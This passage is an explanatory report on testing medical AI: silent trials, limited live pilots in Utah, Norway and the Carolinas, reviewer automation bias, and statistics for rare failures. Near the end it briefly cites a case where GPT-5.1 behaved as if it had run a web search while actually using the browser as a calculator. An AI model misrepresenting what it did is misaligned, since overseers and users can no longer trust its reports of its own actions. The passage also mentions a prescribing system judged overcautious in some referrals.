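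At Summa's largest emergency department, an alert threshold of 0.1 would have caught nearly every case, about seven hours ahead on average. It would also have produced 147 alerts a day, about 2% of them correct. A threshold of 0.6 would have caught 84% of cases about four hours ahead, with 29 alerts a day, 20% of them correct. The better threshold depends on how many nurses are available to check the alerts. It can also change after launch, as it did for hospitals whose sepsis alerts rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

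The model had its highest AUROC, 0.960, at a small standalone department, but useful alerts were hardest to get there. With the threshold set so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 27% of sepsis cases at that department, compared with 76% at the largest site. A manager who compared the sites by AUROC alone would have expected the model to catch a larger share of cases at the small department.

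These calculations take little work once a hospital has the data, and it can repeat them for any threshold or window it is considering. But Valan and colleagues advise against choosing the final threshold this way. They recommend running a silent trial first, in which frontline staff check whether the patients the model flags are ones they would want to review.

### How a silent trial works

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Many silent trials share the steps below.

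The deployer first connects the system to its live data and fixes the software version, so that all the results come from the same system. Past records are tidier than live ones. A nurse may have entered a blood pressure time-stamped 2:00 at 2:40, and a test on old records could give the model that reading 40 minutes before it was entered. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists other things that only a live run tests, including whether inputs arrive reliably and whether the system responds quickly enough. Staff also have to make small decisions when they connect the data. For the silent trial on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, they matched each of the model's inputs to a field in their own record and treated a blank oxygen field as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. That is usually sensible, but it would be wrong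 for a patient on oxygen whose nurse forgot to fill in the field.

The system then stores its output where clinicians can't see it. This protects patients from untested advice and prevents the alerts from affecting the measurement of their own accuracy. Sepsis-3 identifies an infection partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may then meet the definition, which makes the alert appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not rule this out, because their hospitals were already acting on version 2's alerts. They found it reassuring that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

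*Transforming sepsis management* raises an ethical problem with hiding the output, because some of the hidden warnings will be correct and a doctor might have acted on them. The usual justification is that nobody knows before the trial whether the warnings do more good than harm. This justification weakens as good results accumulate, which is one reason to decide in advance when the trial will end.

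Next, the deployer needs reference answers to grade the output against. Sometimes the actual outcome provides them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. The hospital compared the predictions with the actual stays for 1,052 admissions, month by month. In other cases, people have to produce the answers. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial in 2025 of AI agents that looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. Human reviewers provided the reference answers for 884 notes. The agents did somewhat worse than in the earlier test on past records, which the researchers had expected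 because patients and note-writing habits change.

Computer rules can produce reference answers with less work, and sepsis studies mostly rely on them. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their rules by reading 35 patient records. Rules that count only patients given antibiotics miss those whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated. If the model flags one of these patients, the test counts the correct alert as false.

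Then someone reads through the individual errors to find what they have in common, because a count of errors alone doesn't show the failure modes. A breakdown of the results can show where to start. The agents that read clinical notes agreed with human reviewers on the certainty of the diagnosis in 83% of notes, but on the severity of the side effect in only 62%, so the severity grades would be the obvious place to start.

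Subgroup checks do something similar for patients. Tufts was also running version 2 silently, and its overall figures there, 62% sensitivity and 88% specificity, conceal large differences by age:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed about two thirds of the cases in younger patients and raised a false alert for about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis. The youngest group has only 54 cases, so the 35% figure for that group is imprecise, but the pattern across the groups is consistent. A hospital could set different thresholds by age, or at least warn staff that the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a 25-year-old doesn't have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, performance also varied by location. The AUROC for sepsis within eight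 hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient's data indicate illness.

Some dangerous inputs may not turn up during the trial, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing the system on difficult cases, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before moving to the next stage.

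The last step is to compare the results with exit criteria, the conditions the system has to meet before anyone sees its output. A hospital might require (the numbers are illustrative) that a sepsis alert catch at least 60% of cases with no more than 30 alerts a day, that its inputs arrive on time for nearly all patients, and that it not perform much worse for any one age group. It is better to write the criteria down before the trial starts, because people who have spent months on a project can come to see weak results as acceptable.

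### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A trial in the British National Health Service shows how a silent run can settle a practical question. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester planned to use to sort chest X-rays, so that radiologists would read the most suspicious first. The software recognizes 124 findings, such as a mass or fluid around the lung, but none of them is "cancer," so each site has to decide before going live which findings should move an X-ray up the queue.

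The researchers studied 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer, whose X-rays had looked abnormal to the radiologist at the time, to measure how many known cancers a given set of findings would catch. They also ran the system in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024, to measure how many ordinary X-rays the same set would prioritize.

The comparison covered three sets of findings. The smallest contained only findings at least five times as common in the cancer group as in the ordinary group. The largest contained every finding that the supplier and clinical leads had rated as potentially significant. A panel of radiologists, radiographers and lung doctors chose the findings for the third set, using a spreadsheet that showed the effect of adding or removing each one.

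| Set of findings | Known cancers flagged | Ordinary X-rays moved up | Estimated cancers among them | Estimated cancers not moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest statistical link (18) | 90.8% | 1,490 | 125 | 13 |
| Panel's selection (32) | 95.9% | 2,987 | 132 | 6 |
| All potentially significant (41) | 97.3% | 5,234 | 134 | 4 |

The panel's choice moves up about 1,500 more X-rays over two months than the smallest set and catches seven more cancers. The largest set would move up another 2,250 to catch two more. These figures make the panel's choice look reasonable, and the trusts used the results in the safety case for live use.

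The doctors' judgment mattered because the statistics alone could mislead. Curved spines and thin bones were more common in the cancer group because its patients were on average more than ten years older. A purely statistical rule might have moved elderly people with these conditions to the front of the queue.

The trial is weaker as a measurement of accuracy. Nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1% did, in line with earlier British audits, and calculated the estimates in the table from that. Changing the assumption to 0.5% or 2% barely affected the specificity, but the number of cancers is still a guess. They also chose the panel's set and scored it on the same patients, so it may do less well on new patients. The cancer group left out cancers that the original radiologist hadn't noticed, so the 95.9% doesn't show whether the software finds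 what people overlook. Bramley and colleagues, who include employees of the software's maker and of the company that supplied the platform, acknowledge most of this and describe their figures as indicative.

They also report that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the queue would be free of detectable cancer, but if 1% of all the X-rays show cancer, as assumed, that figure would be 99% even if the system moved none of them up.

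### What silent trials usually leave out

Manchester's lack of reference answers is fairly typical. Tikhomirov and colleagues searched for silent trials of medical AI published from 2015 to 2025, screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC and the positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also reported comparatively little about the people who would use the system or how they would interact with it.

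In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov said that some of the trials used measures that weren't clinically useful and others reported the bare minimum. Her co-author Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, would like to make them mandatory. A requirement might not achieve much without that guidance, because a hospital could meet it by running the software for a month and reporting an AUROC.

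It would also be hard on small hospitals. *The silent trial* (2022) says a site needs enough patients to finish a trial in a reasonable time, people with AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Many hospitals that don't even test their models on past records are unlikely to have all four.

Some of the omissions are easy to fix. A deployer can show a nurse last week's hidden alerts and ask what she would have done with them. Her answers might reveal that the wording is confusing or that the alert would go to the wrong person. They less reliably predict what she will do at four in the morning with six other patients.

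### How people respond, and what happens to patients

Neither test can show how clinicians will respond to the output or whether patients will do better, because no clinician receives the output in time to act. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about laboratories, where a silent run can measure a system's accuracy and speed but not whether pathologists finish their reports sooner.

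The tests can at least indicate how much the alerts could help. In the four health systems that tested version 2, its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. If they had usually come later than that sign, there would be little point in showing them to anyone. But an early warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it and that patient benefits from earlier treatment.

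Evidence from live use suggests that how quickly clinicians respond to an alert matters. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so the patients who got prompt responses may have differed in other ways or been on better-run wards.

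A model's accuracy may not predict how much it helps patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1, the model that had performed poorly at Michigan. The alert may have helped by making staff more attentive to sepsis in general. Staff may also have begun to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

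If radiologists in Manchester read some X-rays sooner, they will probably read others later, including some that show serious conditions other than cancer. Bramley and colleagues say that someone should study the effect of those delays. The shadow run couldn't measure that effect because it didn't change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays.

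## Limited live use under human review

Once clinicians can see a system's output, its mistakes can reach patients. Deployers therefore usually start with a few users and with cases where a wrong answer does little damage, and have a person check the results. The checking protects patients and gives the deployer a record of the system's mistakes. Pilots with easy cases and attentive experts are the safest, but they reveal the least about ordinary use.

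### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The state normally requires a license to practice medicine, but it can relax such rules for a single company for a limited time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

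| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| About the next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

The middle row is based on a quote from Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Becker's Hospital Review instead reported that this stage ends at the 500th patient overall, which would mean it covers about 400 patients.

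The limits on the system's task probably protect patients as much as the review does. Only adults with mild to moderate acne can take part. They answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the system picks from a fixed set of approved topical treatments. Anyone who needs pills or isn't improving goes to a clinician. A poor choice from that list will usually cause some irritation and waste a few weeks.

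Each step changes what the review can achieve. A physician who approves prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one, while a physician who reads them at the end of the day can only call the patient, who may already have used the cream. With weekly samples, most prescriptions are never reviewed. The physician can still estimate how often the system goes wrong, but will mostly learn of individual mistakes from patients' weekly check-ins.

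The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow its written proposal. Nolla may not use the exemption for any other service, and all parties must sign any change to the plan. These rules make it harder for a pilot to grow informally, for instance by adding a drug that patients keep asking for. Nolla's terms of use also may not disclaim liability for medical harm.

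### When to loosen the review

The number of patients a system has handled is a weak reason on its own to relax review, because that number grows whether or not the system performs well. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool in one of the state's clinical pilots ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians checking it before it moves to lighter monitoring, and it stays at its current level if it falls short.

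In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The original agreement let the system move past full review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed this to 250 within each group of medications. Under the old rule, the system might have qualified mostly on blood pressure pills, for example, and then renewed psychiatric drugs even though physicians had checked few of its renewals for them. The same reasoning applies to any system that handles several kinds of cases.

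Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still checked everything. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. TechTarget reported that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, since it apparently covered only the cases where the first physician had hesitated. All these physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun its own review.

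Physicians also considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the requests it passed to them for clinical reasons. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, but state officials said they welcomed overcaution in a new system and were in no hurry to reduce it. This seems sensible, because each adjustment would make the system somewhat different from the one physicians had checked.

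Utah's pilots also show what a deployer might log. Nolla must send the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. Doctronic also rated each disagreement between its system and a physician by medical risk. In the first three months, these ratings ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk," according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The ratings are useful because a 9% disagreement rate is less serious if physicians wanted a recent blood test than if the drug was dangerous. The office had no solid evidence of benefits at that point because it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

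Utah's medical licensing board learned of the refill pilot only after the system was live, and in an April 2026 letter called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and board members helped develop the acne pilot.

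### A fracture detector in Norway

Hospitals can use a similar arrangement without making patients wait for the reviewer. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian health trust with four hospitals and a smaller unit, introduced BoneView one hospital at a time. The software marks suspected fractures on X-rays, and all five sites were using it by December 2023. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) follows the project for four years, starting with the purchase, and draws on 65 interviews.

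The radiologists at first doubted the vendor's documentation, even though BoneView had the mark it needed for sale in Europe. The trust therefore tested the software on 1,600 images at the first hospital and about 300 at the others. Its sensitivity and specificity were close to the vendor's figures, which reassured the radiologists.

In live use, the radiographers who take the X-rays act on the result immediately:

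| BoneView's confidence | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Goes to orthopedics |
| 50% to 90% | Waits for a radiologist to look at the image, as before |
| Below 50% | Usually goes home |

Radiologists then read every image the next day. If BoneView has missed a fracture, the hospital calls the patient back, usually with little harm done. This is partly why the trust chose fractures for its first AI system. The arrangement would not work for sepsis, where a day's delay can be fatal.

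The radiologists also review the patients whom the software cleared, so they can find missed fractures as well as false alarms. Severinsen and colleagues don't report how many patients the hospitals had to call back, which another hospital would probably want to know first.

In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home immediately, saving about 55 days of waiting in total, or a little under an hour each. The radiologists saved little time because they still read every image. Full review makes a tool safer to try, but it often removes much of the labor saving that the deployer bought the tool for, so there is pressure to relax it. The trust is considering letting radiographers discharge patients with certain fracture types without a radiologist's oversight. Radiologists told the researchers that BoneView still made too many mistakes to work alone. It had trouble with children and older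 adults, and with telling old fractures from new ones.

Live use also revealed problems with how BoneView fit into radiographers' work. It took between one and five minutes to return a result, and a radiographer may handle 60 X-rays in a shift, so even two minutes each could add up to two hours. A silent trial could have measured the delay, but not the radiographers' reaction to their new role. They were the main users, but nobody had consulted them beforehand. Many liked the added responsibility, while some objected to taking it on without extra training or pay.

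The researchers used the NASSS framework throughout and discussed their findings with the project team every three weeks. This helped early on, when their interviews showed that radiologists wanted a local test. But parts of the framework fit poorly. "Fracture" covers injuries all over the body, so the domain for the patient's condition had no single condition to describe, and the researchers used it for findings that fit no other domain. They also found that NASSS didn't capture change over time well, such as the radiologists' gradual shift from skepticism to interest in more advanced tools.

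### A note-writing tool in the Carolinas

Software that drafts text is harder to check, because there is rarely a single right answer to compare the draft with. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a system of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, chose a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note.

McLeod first had staff act out 15 scripted visits with three of its doctors, and the vendors' tools wrote notes from the conversations. The scripts included strong accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. A panel of 25 people then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor's tool had written them. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points, vendor 2 had 44 and vendor 3 had 25. McLeod dropped a fourth vendor over price and contract terms.

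The two leading vendors then demonstrated how their products worked inside the hospital's electronic records. About 90% of the physicians who saw both demonstrations preferred vendor 2, whose product could also summarize charts and help with billing. The technical reviewers agreed, and McLeod's leaders canceled a planned side-by-side trial. McLeod then bought vendor 2's tool, although it had come second in a careful blind test of the notes. The extra features may well have justified this choice, but the side-by-side trial would have shown how much note quality McLeod gave up.

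The 90-day pilot began in October 2024. To limit license costs and get consistent use, McLeod restricted it to clinicians in the top 30% for efficiency at writing notes. The group then shrank further:

| Step | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Started the pilot | 49 |
| Kept using the tool | 39 |
| Used it enough, and had enough earlier data, for the analysis | 23 |

Among those 23, the median time spent on a note fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. After-hours work fell from 5.6 to 3.6 hours every four weeks, but that change narrowly missed statistical significance. McLeod estimated $2,629 in extra revenue per clinician per month, but only $379 of this came from billing for more complex visits. The rest came from an 8.5% rise in visits by established patients, even though the leaders had asked clinicians to use any time saved to cut after-hours work.

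These numbers come from people who were already fast and liked the tool enough to keep using it. Slower colleagues might save more time, as Frost suggests, or might struggle with the tool and give up. There was also no comparison group, so a busy autumn could explain some of the rise in visits. McLeod rolled the tool out to the whole system in January 2025, and about 81% of the 250 clinicians who have started using it since then have continued. This suggests that clinicians like the tool, but it is weaker evidence that the tool is accurate.

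McLeod added no audits of the notes during the pilot. Eighteen of the 49 clinicians answered a survey, and all gave the tool the top score for how likely they were to recommend it. Their median rating for its accuracy was 7.5 out of 10. It would be useful to know why they didn't rate it higher. Drafting tools can invent details, as Bodanki and colleagues (2026) found in their study of a generative tool built into patient records.

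### What a small first group can find

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, introduced a similar tool and checked its notes more closely. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a first phase with 20 clinicians at 12 clinics, starting in June 2024. Professional coders, who assign the standard diagnosis codes used for billing, reviewed the notes the clinicians signed.

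The accuracy of the diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Clinicians had previously written their assessments in a format that linked each one to a listed diagnosis. The tool wrote ordinary prose without those links, so a note could describe the patient correctly and still lead to the wrong code. UW Health introduced a new template on July 20, less than four weeks after the start, and trained the clinicians to use it. Accuracy then returned to its earlier level.

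Limited live use is meant to catch faults like this one, which lay in how the notes fitted the hospital's billing routine and so would not have shown up in a vendor's accuracy figure. Twenty users were enough to find it because it affected so many notes. They would have been much less likely to find a mistake that happens once in several thousand visits.

Coders spent almost 600 hours on the checking, and UW Health decided it couldn't review a larger group by hand. It had a language model read each note and list the diagnosis codes, so coders could focus on the notes where its list differed most from the clinician's. In a test on 200 notes, the model's average overlap with the coders' own lists was 0.54 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of three codes that share two would score 2/4, or 0.5. The model was therefore a rough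 filter, and an error it shared with the clinician would probably go undetected.

UW Health's users also had a help desk, training videos and a team that quickly fixed problems. This support helps a deployer find faults, but it can make a tool look easier to use than it will be after wider rollout, when a new clinician may get only a link to a web page. For the last few weeks of the pilot, the deployer can cut support to the level later users will get and see whether use or accuracy falls.

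### Comparing people with and without the tool

McLeod's before-and-after figures combine the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed that autumn. Adding a comparison group would at least partly separate them. Suppose that clinicians with a tool cut their daily time on notes from 60 to 50 minutes, while clinicians without it go from 60 to 55 over the same weeks. The tool's estimated effect is then 5 minutes, not 10. Researchers call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool, which is doubtful if the users volunteered and the others did not.

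Random assignment deals with that problem. A hospital with too few licenses for everyone can draw lots for who gets one first and compare the two groups until the remaining licenses arrive. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two note-writing tools or to neither. Compared with doctors who had neither, those using one tool spent about 10% less time on notes, while those using the other showed no clear change. McLeod's 28% came from a different product and different clinicians, but the contrast suggests how much an uncontrolled pilot among keen users might overstate the benefit.

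In a *stepped-wedge* trial, everyone eventually gets the tool, but sites or people start in random order. UW Health chose this design for its second phase because it had already bought the licenses and could not train everyone at once. It randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves that would start six weeks apart over a 24-week trial. In the usual layout for such a trial, the waves look like this:

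| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 clinicians) | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Wave 2 (22 clinicians) | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Wave 3 (22 clinicians) | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

Researchers can compare each clinician before and after they start using the tool. In the middle 12 weeks, they can also compare clinicians who have the tool with those who don't yet. The second comparison matters because use of the tool rises steadily through the trial. If flu season arrives in week 19, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the extra work look like an effect of the tool. The analysis therefore has to estimate the effect of each period separately from the effect of the tool.

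The design also has drawbacks. If the vendor updates the software in week 13, the third wave never uses the version that the first wave started with. Clinicians who are waiting may pick up habits from colleagues who have started. The deployer also plans to give everyone the tool before knowing the trial's result, so someone has to be willing to withdraw it. UW Health's plan allowed for withdrawal if the trial showed no benefit.

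Random order doesn't make the participants typical, either. UW Health recruited clinicians who had expressed interest and excluded those reluctant to give up a human scribe. It chose a sample of 66 to have a 90% chance of detecting a meaningful change in clinicians' well-being, the main outcome. A trial of that size can be quite informative about burnout but reveal little about rare, dangerous errors in notes.

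### What DECIDE-AI asks for

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published a checklist for studies at this stage, *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, better known as DECIDE-AI. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers should report:

- how they recruited the users, and what training the users had;
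- the system's version, its inputs and how the output appeared on screen;
- when in the course of care people used it, and who made the final decision;
- any changes to the system during the study;
- how often users agreed with the output, and why they departed from it;
- errors, malfunctions and harm, and how the researchers looked for them;
- how easy the system was to use, and how long people took to learn it.

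The item about changes is easy to neglect. UW Health's record is useful largely because it gives the date of the new template, so readers can tell which results came before it. Frost describes in detail how users were chosen, so readers can see how unusual they were, but it does not list the errors in the notes.

DECIDE-AI covers reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy it by describing its design honestly. A deployer that doesn't plan to publish could still use the checklist to decide what to log. For each case, the deployer would want to record at least the software version, the output, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any change. Without the original output, nobody can later tell whether the system wrote a correct note or a doctor fixed it.

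### Reviewers who miss errors

All of these arrangements depend on reviewers noticing when the system is wrong, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

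| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A deployer that uses senior doctors as reviewers in the pilot and junior doctors afterward should expect the junior doctors to miss more errors.

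One proposed remedy is to add explanations to the system's advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without help. Many clinicians followed the advice even though the images sometimes highlighted plainly irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

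Training doesn't seem to be enough, either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. The advice was correct for one group, but for the other it contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73%.

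Making people think first has worked somewhat better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. They liked the process less, which may be a problem on a busy ward. The participants were not clinicians, and nobody's health was at stake.

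None of these experiments shows how often reviewers would miss errors in a real pilot. The researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, and participants may take less care with an invented patient. On the other hand, a physician who has approved 80 sound prescriptions in a row may be less alert than someone in a one-hour experiment.

Automation bias also makes agreement rates hard to interpret. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If reviewers never object to a correct recommendation, then:

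agreement rate = 1 − (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch)

Very different systems can produce the same 96%:

| Wrong recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Agreement rate | Errors that get through, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All | 96% | 0 |
| 8% | Half | 96% | 4 |
| 20% | One fifth | 96% | 16 |

The last row is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that it describes Nolla's system. But a deployer that loosens review once agreement is high can't tell from the agreement rate alone which row describes its system. If reviewers grow less careful, the rate will rise, so the system may appear to improve just before the deployer gives it more freedom.

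The deployer can estimate the catch rate separately. For a random sample of cases, a reviewer can write down an answer before seeing the system's, and someone else can compare the two. This takes longer than approving a draft, but a sample of perhaps one case in ten may be manageable. The deployer can also add a few known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airport security does by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. Someone then has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient.

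## How many cases it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose reviewers check 500 outputs from an AI system and find nothing wrong. The system could still fail once in 1,000 cases, since a system with that failure rate has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without a failure. A clean record can rule out only higher failure rates.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a share p of cases, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, then each case has a chance of 1 − p of going well. The chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

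(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. A deployer that wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6, because ln(0.01) is about −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level this way for small early trials.

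| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives an example that fits the first row. A hospital with too few heart-monitored beds puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds, and the first 100 come to no harm. The true risk of harm could still be as high as 3%. In Utah's acne pilot, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first 100 patients. Even if all 100 prescriptions turned out to be sound, the true rate of unsound prescriptions could also be as high as 3%.

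The last column matters most to a deployer that is about to expand. After 500 clean cases, a rollout to 100,000 patients a year could bring as many as 600 failures annually, at the pessimistic end of the range. If the failure rate were 0.1%, there would be about 100, and the pilot would more likely than not have found none of them. Either number might be tolerable if a failure means a wasted tube of cream, but neither would be if it means the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

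Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many cases a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure: 299 if the system fails in 1% of cases, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. A pilot with a few hundred cases can therefore find common failures fairly reliably, but will usually miss one that happens once in 10,000 cases.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two. One failure in 500 cases gives a limit of just under 1%.

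### Why 500 cases may count as fewer

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share s, the chance that a case produces a failure they notice is p × s. The same derivation then gives:

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

With 500 cases and reviewers who catch 60% of failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. At 100,000 cases, that means up to 1,000 failures, compared with 600 if reviewers caught every one. A deployer can estimate the catch rate, s, by planting known errors, but a small test leaves that estimate uncertain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as about 40%, which would raise the limit to 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

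A subgroup has fewer cases, so its limit is higher. If 50 of the 500 patients were children, the limit for children is 3/50, or 6%, however low the limit is for all patients.

Failures can also come in clusters. One doctor's unusual way of dictating may repeatedly cause errors in a note-writing tool, so 25 notes from one doctor are less informative than one note from each of 25 doctors. The standard correction divides the number of cases by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With 25 cases per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. So 500 notes from 20 doctors count as about 147 independent notes, and the limit rises to about 2%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough approximation, but clustering always makes a record with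 no failures less reassuring.

What counts as one case also matters. An international standard for factory inspection, BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, assumes that defects occur independently. If defects in the same item may share a cause, it suggests recording only whether the item passed. A drafted note with three linked errors would then count as one failed note.

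Kaur found a less obvious version of this problem in the published safety results for Claude 2, an older language model from Anthropic. The testers gave it 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. They reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced such a response, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

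The count of relevant cases falls most abruptly when the model is updated. If the vendor updates it after case 400, only the last 100 cases involve the version now in use, and strictly speaking the limit is back to 3%. That may be too harsh, since many updates change little and the deployer can rerun the old cases on the new version. But an update can also introduce a failure that the old version never had, which no number of clean cases on the old version could rule out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

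Together, these corrections reduce the original 500 cases to the equivalent of about 88 when reviewers catch 60% of failures and the design effect is 3.4, which makes the limit roughly 3.4%.

### Testing case by case

The rule of three applies when the deployer chose the number of cases in advance. But results from a pilot arrive one at a time, and people want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Sequential testing* lets them check after every case whether they can stop. The classic method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for factory inspection, compares two failure rates.

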